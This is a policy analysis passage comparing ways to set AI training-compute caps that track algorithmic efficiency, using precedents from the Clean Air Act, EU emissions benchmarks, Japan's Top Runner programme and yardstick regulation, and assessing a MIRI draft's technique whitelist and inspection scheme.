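Under the Clean Air Act (U.S. Code, 2014), the main American law on air pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency sorts factories and other sources of hazardous substances such as mercury into categories and sets an emission standard for each. For existing sources, the standard must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 per cent, or by the best five if the category has fewer than 30 sources. A new source must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar source.

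The European Union's emissions trading system uses a similar average for a milder purpose. Companies must hand over an allowance for each tonne of greenhouse gas they emit, and many factories get some allowances free. The free amount depends on a benchmark for each product, derived from the average emissions of the most efficient 10 per cent of plants (European Commission, *Update of benchmark values for the years 2021*, 2021). A plant that emits more than the benchmark may keep operating but must buy allowances for the difference. For hydrogen, for example, only the five most efficient plants would get all the allowances they needed (López Hernández, *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*, 2026).

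Using the top percentage of a group works poorly when the group is small. The Commission based its update for styrene, a raw material for plastics, on ten plants, so the most efficient 10 per cent was a single plant. For adipic acid, used to make nylon, it had only five plants, and the best plant's figure was less than half the median.

If ten AI developers could afford a run near the cap, their top 10 per cent would likewise be one company, the leading laboratory. The regulator would again rely on that company's measurement, and the company would have the same reasons to hide its progress.

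Averaging a fixed number of developers avoids this but loosens the cap. Take the leading laboratory, with an efficiency of 4, and seven developers using public methods, with efficiencies of 2, 1.6, 1.3, 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. The table applies the level rule, with a ceiling K of 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, to geometric averages of the best few:

| Developers in the average | Index | Cap (FLOP) | Effective compute open to the leading laboratory | Effective compute open to a developer with an efficiency of 1 |
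|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best one | 4 | 2.5 × 10^23 | K | 0.25 K |
| Best two | 2.8 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 1.4 K | 0.35 K |
| Best five | 1.8 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 2.3 K | 0.57 K |
| All eight | 1.1 | 8.8 × 10^23 | 3.5 K | 0.88 K |

The EPA's rule for small categories would put five of the eight developers in the average. A percentage would also be easy to manipulate. If twelve inefficient developers joined these eight, the top 10 per cent would grow from one developer to two, and the cap would rise by 41 per cent.

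Small groups are also hard to keep anonymous. Timmermans (2022), then an Executive Vice-President of the Commission, told the European Parliament that the emission figures for individual plants were confidential and that the Commission published only aggregates and a curve for each product. If a curve showed five unlabelled points for five well-known AI companies, people would soon be able to work out which point belonged to which company.

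The more basic difficulty is that pollution standards use the cleanest plants, which do the least harm, to show what dirtier plants could achieve and to bring them closer to that level. Under a training cap, however, the most efficient developer can build the most dangerous model, and an inefficient one can comply by training a smaller model. Adding weaker performers to the average therefore relaxes the limit on the developer that most needs restraining.

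Some protections in the pollution laws also suit industries that improve more slowly than AI. In categories with at least 30 sources, the Clean Air Act excludes from the average used to set a standard any source that first achieved the lowest achievable emission rate within roughly 18 months before the EPA proposes the standard. This keeps a company's latest investment from immediately tightening the rules. If a regulator ignored the last 18 months of progress at a leading laboratory whose efficiency was growing fourfold a year, the laboratory could reach eight times the ceiling. The Act also requires a review only every eight years, and at that rate the laboratory would become about 65,000 times as efficient between reviews.

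### Limits on how fast a benchmark may move

European law limits how quickly the benchmarks can change. For 2026 to 2030, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) compares the best plants' emissions in 2021 and 2022 with the original benchmarks and extends the trend to 2027–28. The total reduction over 20 years must be between 6 and 50 per cent.

These limits can keep a benchmark from matching the performance it is meant to follow. The most efficient plants emit 7.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule of heat, but the heat benchmark is 31.2 because the limits stopped it from falling faster. The benchmark for hot metal, the molten iron used to make steel, is 1.248 tonnes per tonne of product, although the best plants average 1.360. Those plants had not improved since the original benchmark was set, but the law still required the benchmark to fall by 6 per cent.

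A similar limit would protect developers from a sudden error in the efficiency index, but it would also make the index slow to reflect real discoveries. Suppose the index follows the leading laboratory but may rise no more than fourfold a year. One year, the laboratory finds a method as valuable as the transformer, and this raises its efficiency 7.2-fold on top of the fourfold growth it would have had anyway. It can then reach 7.2 K. If its growth returns to fourfold a year, the index never catches up. Even if growth slows to threefold, catching up takes almost seven years.

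Governments can also dispute the values that a formula produces. López Hernández reports that Italy, and later Czechia, Greece, Poland and Romania, asked the Commission to keep the old benchmarks until a wider reform. Seventeen countries voted for the new values, five against, and five abstained. The Commission adopted the new values but promised a separate proposal to give more free allowances under the heat and fuel benchmarks. That dispute was about the cost of allowances, whereas a training cap would determine whether a company could build a model at all, so the pressure to freeze its index could be stronger.

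### Best product on the market, with time to catch up

Japan's Top Runner programme sets energy-efficiency targets for appliances, vehicles and building materials. It began with a 1998 change in the law and covered 31 kinds of product by 2015. According to the official guide, *Top Runner Program* (2015), officials and manufacturers measure the products on sale, find the most efficient, add the improvement they expect from new technology, and set a deadline three to ten years away. Manufacturers that fall short can face recommendations, public announcements, orders and fines, according to an outline from APEC, a forum of Pacific economies.

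A regulator of training compute could likewise announce a future cap. Suppose it measures the leading laboratory's efficiency at 4 today and expects it to quadruple every year for three years. The target index is 4 × 4^3 = 256, which gives a cap of 3.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Developers would know the cap before they bought chips or hired staff. But if the cap stayed at today's 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP until the deadline, the laboratory could reach 64 K just before the new cap took effect.

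The regulator would therefore need to lower the cap in steps, each based on a forecast. If the laboratory's efficiency grew fivefold a year instead of fourfold, it could still reach about twice the ceiling by the third year. Developers also need less notice than appliance makers, who have to redesign a refrigerator to meet a stricter target. A developer can obey a lower cap at once by training a smaller model.

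Top Runner requires the products a manufacturer sells in each category to meet an efficiency target on average, weighted by units sold. A company may therefore keep selling an inefficient television if it sells enough sets that beat the target. A training cap can't allow such averaging, because the model trained with the most compute is the one that matters for safety. If a developer's ten models had to average 10^23 FLOP, it could train nine with 10^22 and the tenth with 9.1 × 10^23.

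When officials look for the best product, they also exclude some goods, including custom-made goods, goods sold below cost to improve a company's image, and goods using technology with a very small market share and an uncertain future. According to the guide, a target based on such technology could drive ordinary products off the market. A private training method used by one company would fall into this last category, so the same exclusion would remove the methods that a safety cap most needs to cover.

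Japanese officials still consider an excluded technology when they estimate how much efficiency could improve by the deadline. Regulators setting a training cap could similarly measure public methods and make a separate allowance for private ones.

### The published recipe with a safety margin

One way to make that allowance is to divide the cap by a safety margin, m, as well as by the efficiency of the best published recipe, E_P:

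C(t) = K ÷ (m × E_P(t))

In the running example, the leading laboratory starts with an efficiency of 4 and the published recipe with 2. Multiplying the recipe's efficiency by a margin of 2 gives a cap of 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which limits the laboratory to exactly the ceiling. But the laboratory's efficiency grows fourfold a year and the recipe's 3.5-fold, so after two years the two efficiencies are 64 and 24.5. The cap is then about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the laboratory can reach 64 ÷ (2 × 24.5), or about 1.3, times the ceiling.

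| Developer | At the start | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | K | 1.3 K | 1.9 K |
| User of the best published recipe | 0.5 K | 0.5 K | 0.5 K |
| Median developer | 0.25 K | 0.18 K | 0.12 K |
| Margin needed to hold the laboratory at K | 2 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

The required margin grows by about 14 per cent a year. If the regulator checked it every two years, it could set an initial margin of 2.6, which would keep the laboratory at or below the ceiling until the next check. Users of the published recipe would then be limited to 0.38 K. Every increase in the margin lowers the capability that many developers can reach, in order to guard against a few that may have better methods.

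The regulator still has to learn something about private methods to choose the margin, but it needs only an upper limit on the laboratory's advantage and can publish a rounded margin. Rivals would learn less from a margin that rose from 2 to 3 than from a cap that followed the laboratory's efficiency every year. A sudden discovery would still let the laboratory exceed the ceiling until the regulator changed the margin.

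A margin that officials revise promptly could also remove one penalty for publishing. Suppose the leading laboratory publishes all its private methods on the first day. The recipe's efficiency rises from 2 to 4, and no private advantage remains, so the regulator can lower the margin from 2 to 1. The cap doesn't change, so the laboratory can still reach K, and so can any rival that adopts its methods. If the margin stayed at 2, publication would halve the cap, and the laboratory could reach only 0.5 K.

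The Clean Air Act has a comparable second stage. The best performers show what is technically achievable, but their emissions may still be harmful. Within eight years of setting a technology-based standard, the EPA must tighten it if necessary to leave "an ample margin of safety" for public health. For substances that may cause cancer, it must set a further standard if the most exposed person still faces an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more. The matching check for a training cap would be on the most capable model that any developer could lawfully train.

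### Judging each developer by the others

The economist Andrei Shleifer proposed another solution in 1985, for regulating monopolies such as utilities. If a regulator sets a company's price equal to that company's costs, the company gains nothing by cutting them. Under Shleifer's scheme, called yardstick competition, each company's price depends on the costs of similar companies elsewhere.

Suppose three water companies each spend $10 to supply a unit of water, and each may charge the average cost of the other two. If the first cuts its cost to $8, it can still charge $10 and keep the $2 difference. The other two may now charge only $9, so they have to cut their own costs or lose money. Shleifer noted that the regulator must be prepared to let a company that doesn't cut its costs go bankrupt.

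Under a yardstick version of the level rule, each developer's cap would be the ceiling divided by the average efficiency of all other developers. A developer's own progress would not affect its cap, so it would have no individual reason to hide improvements from the regulator. It might even want the regulator to see them, since they would lower its rivals' caps. Developers would still have a common interest in understating their efficiency, because if all of them reported half the true figure, all their caps would double.

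The scheme fails when one developer is far ahead. The table shows its result after two years for three developers, one from each reference group in the running example, again using geometric averages.

| Developer | Own efficiency | Average of the other two | Cap (FLOP) | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | 64 | 14.8 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 4.3 K |
| User of the best published recipe | 24.5 | 24 | 4.2 × 10^22 | 1.0 K |
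| Median developer | 9 | 39.6 | 2.5 × 10^22 | 0.23 K |

The yardstick gives a developer a higher cap when its rivals are less efficient, so the leading laboratory gets the highest cap and the median developer gets the lowest. Under any common cap, the laboratory could reach about seven times the median developer's effective compute. The yardstick raises that ratio to 19.

Utility regulators can reduce this problem by adjusting for visible differences, such as how spread out a water company's customers are. The leading AI laboratory differs from its rivals mainly in methods the rivals can't see, so a regulator would have to measure those methods to make a similar adjustment. The regulator would also need several comparable companies. In England and Wales, the authorities review mergers between large water companies partly because each merger leaves the regulator with fewer companies to compare.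 Few AI developers are near the frontier, even without mergers.

### A separate cap for each developer

The regulator could instead divide the ceiling by each developer's own efficiency:

C_j(t) = K ÷ E_j(t)

In the running example, the level rule gave a different cap for each reference group. All three caps would then apply at once, each to its own developers. After two years they would be 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP for the leading laboratory, 4.1 × 10^22 for a user of the published recipe and 1.1 × 10^23 for the median developer. Every developer could reach K and none could lawfully go further, which is impossible under a common cap.

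Capping every developer at the same effective compute gives them very different limits on raw compute. After two years, the median developer may use seven times as many operations as the leading laboratory for one model. The median developer has to pay for the extra operations, so the higher limit isn't necessarily a reward for inefficiency. This rule suits a regulator who fears any model above K. It is less suitable if the danger depends on how many organisations can reach K, since any organisation with enough money can.

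Individual caps could also better protect developers' secrets. A common cap has to be public, but the regulator could tell each developer its own cap in confidence, so rivals could not use that cap to work out the developer's efficiency. But the public could not then check whether the regulator had treated companies fairly.

The drawback is that someone has to measure every developer. The matched runs that compare a private method with the base-year method take about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per developer. Not counting any tuning, the total for 300 developers is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly twice what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. A regulator could reduce the work by applying the leading laboratory's cap to everyone by default and measuring only developers that asked for a higher one. Many small developers would not need to ask, at least at first.

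Individual caps give every developer an incentive to hide improvements, whereas a common index gives that incentive mainly to the leading laboratory. A developer could submit an old method, receive a generous cap and then train with a better one. If a median developer obtained the leading laboratory's methods after two years, it could reach 7.1 K before its next assessment.

The regulator could close much of this gap by setting a cap for each training run instead of each company. The developer would submit its code and data, the assessor would measure the efficiency of that method, and the permit would cover only that method. A better method hidden elsewhere in the company would then not help the run. Inspectors would have to check that the developer runs the code it submitted, which the MIRI draft already proposes for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

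### A strict ban with a looser reporting threshold

A law with more than one threshold can use a different reference group for each. For example, it could tie a prohibition to the leading laboratory's efficiency and a reporting threshold to typical practice.

The MIRI draft puts its reporting line at a hundredth of its prohibition. Suppose a regulator keeps that proportion in effective compute, with a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for the prohibition and 10^22 for reporting, and divides each by the efficiency of its own reference group:

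| Threshold | At the start (FLOP) | After two years (FLOP) | After five years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition, tied to the leading laboratory | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.6 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^20 |
| Reporting, tied to typical practice | 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 4.1 × 10^19 |
| Prohibition ÷ reporting threshold | 25 | 14 | 6 |

The thresholds move closer together because the leading laboratory improves faster than typical developers. They would meet after about eleven years, compared with 2.3 years if the reporting line stayed fixed at 10^22 FLOP. The arrangement lets the leading laboratory train somewhat more capable models without reporting them, but after two years these would have only about 7 per cent of the effective compute that the prohibition allows.

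### Thresholds relative to the largest training run

A reporting threshold could avoid the efficiency index by tracking the size of the largest training run. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning give a median forecast of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 for a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. Their 90 per cent intervals for individual years have lower bounds of 6 or 7 and upper bounds of 25 to 35. By contrast, their median totals for a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP imply that the number of new models a year would rise from about 22 in 2025 to about 48 in 2028.

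A steady number of models close to the largest run would help an agency plan its staff, but the forecast is steady largely because of its method. Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing compute between large and small models, measured relative to the largest, much as they did from 2017 to 2023. Under that assumption, the number close to the largest run should grow little. The historical count varied without a clear trend, from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021 and 11 in 2023, which gives the forecast some support.

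Such a threshold doesn't account for efficiency, so it can exclude capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If that were the largest run, the threshold would be a tenth of that, or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would cover GPT-5 but exclude Kimi K2.5, an open model with a similar score that took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning point out that the choice between relative and fixed thresholds depends partly on whether a model's danger comes from its absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold could not prohibit capability above a fixed level, because the threshold rises with the frontier. If the compute used in the largest run grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, the threshold rises twelvefold a year in effective compute.

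The wording would also have to change once a cap applied. A tenth of the largest run "to date" would remain 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and no run within a cap of 10^24 FLOP would reach it. If the rule instead used the largest run in the past year, the threshold would fall with the cap.

### A list of permitted techniques

All these rules are meant to keep up with improving methods, whereas the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to stop developers from using new ones. The coalition's Technical Body would keep an "AI Technique Whitelist", and any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on it. If the list worked perfectly, monitored runs would stop becoming more efficient, and the cap would not have to fall to keep pace.

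Officials would then choose a reference group only once, when they wrote the list. Suppose they included only published methods, and the best combination had an efficiency of 2. A cap of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would hold everyone at K, but the leading laboratory would have to give up its private methods. If officials added those methods, the cap would have to fall to 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The laboratory would also have to disclose its methods, at least to inspectors, because they could not enforce a list they were not allowed to read.

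The date of the list also matters. In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI writes that monitored runs could use algorithms that existed before the agreement, and imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after the post. If efficiency triples each year, a 10^24 FLOP run would by then have three to nine times the effective compute it had when MIRI chose the number. MIRI expects these later models to be more capable, and calls it a gamble that 10^24 FLOP with pre-agreement methods and data would not be enough to create superintelligence.

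American and Chinese inspectors would review the code and data for a monitored run. Inspectors from both countries would have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. The Technical Body would approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer could make during training, and could ask for copies of the partly trained model.

Reading the code might reveal an unfamiliar network design or training algorithm, though a developer could disguise it. Data would be harder to inspect. The draft also regulates methods of selecting and generating data, but a finished dataset doesn't show how its makers chose the text. At the common ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses nearly two trillion tokens, so inspectors could read only a tiny sample. To verify the selection method, they would need the original data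 and the filtering code, and would probably have to rerun part of the filtering.

Inspectors would also learn a good deal about a rival country's technology. The draft forbids them to remove data or storage devices and requires supervised access and a record of who saw what, but it can't stop them from remembering what they read.

Developers could still improve efficiency by finding better settings for permitted techniques or combining them in new ways. Inspectors could look for unexpectedly good models, as an assessor would to catch an understated private method, but they could not easily tell whether a developer had used a forbidden technique or had used permitted ones cleverly.

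Below 10^22 FLOP, where the list does not apply, the draft relies on its research ban to prevent new methods. To enforce the ban, Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. MIRI describes a second gamble, that illicit research would not make 10^22 FLOP enough for superintelligence.

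The Technical Body could add techniques to the list later, perhaps because they made models safer or easier to inspect. If a new technique also cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.3, a cap of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP to keep the same ceiling. To measure that factor, the Technical Body would have to run the same matched tests that an efficiency index requires.
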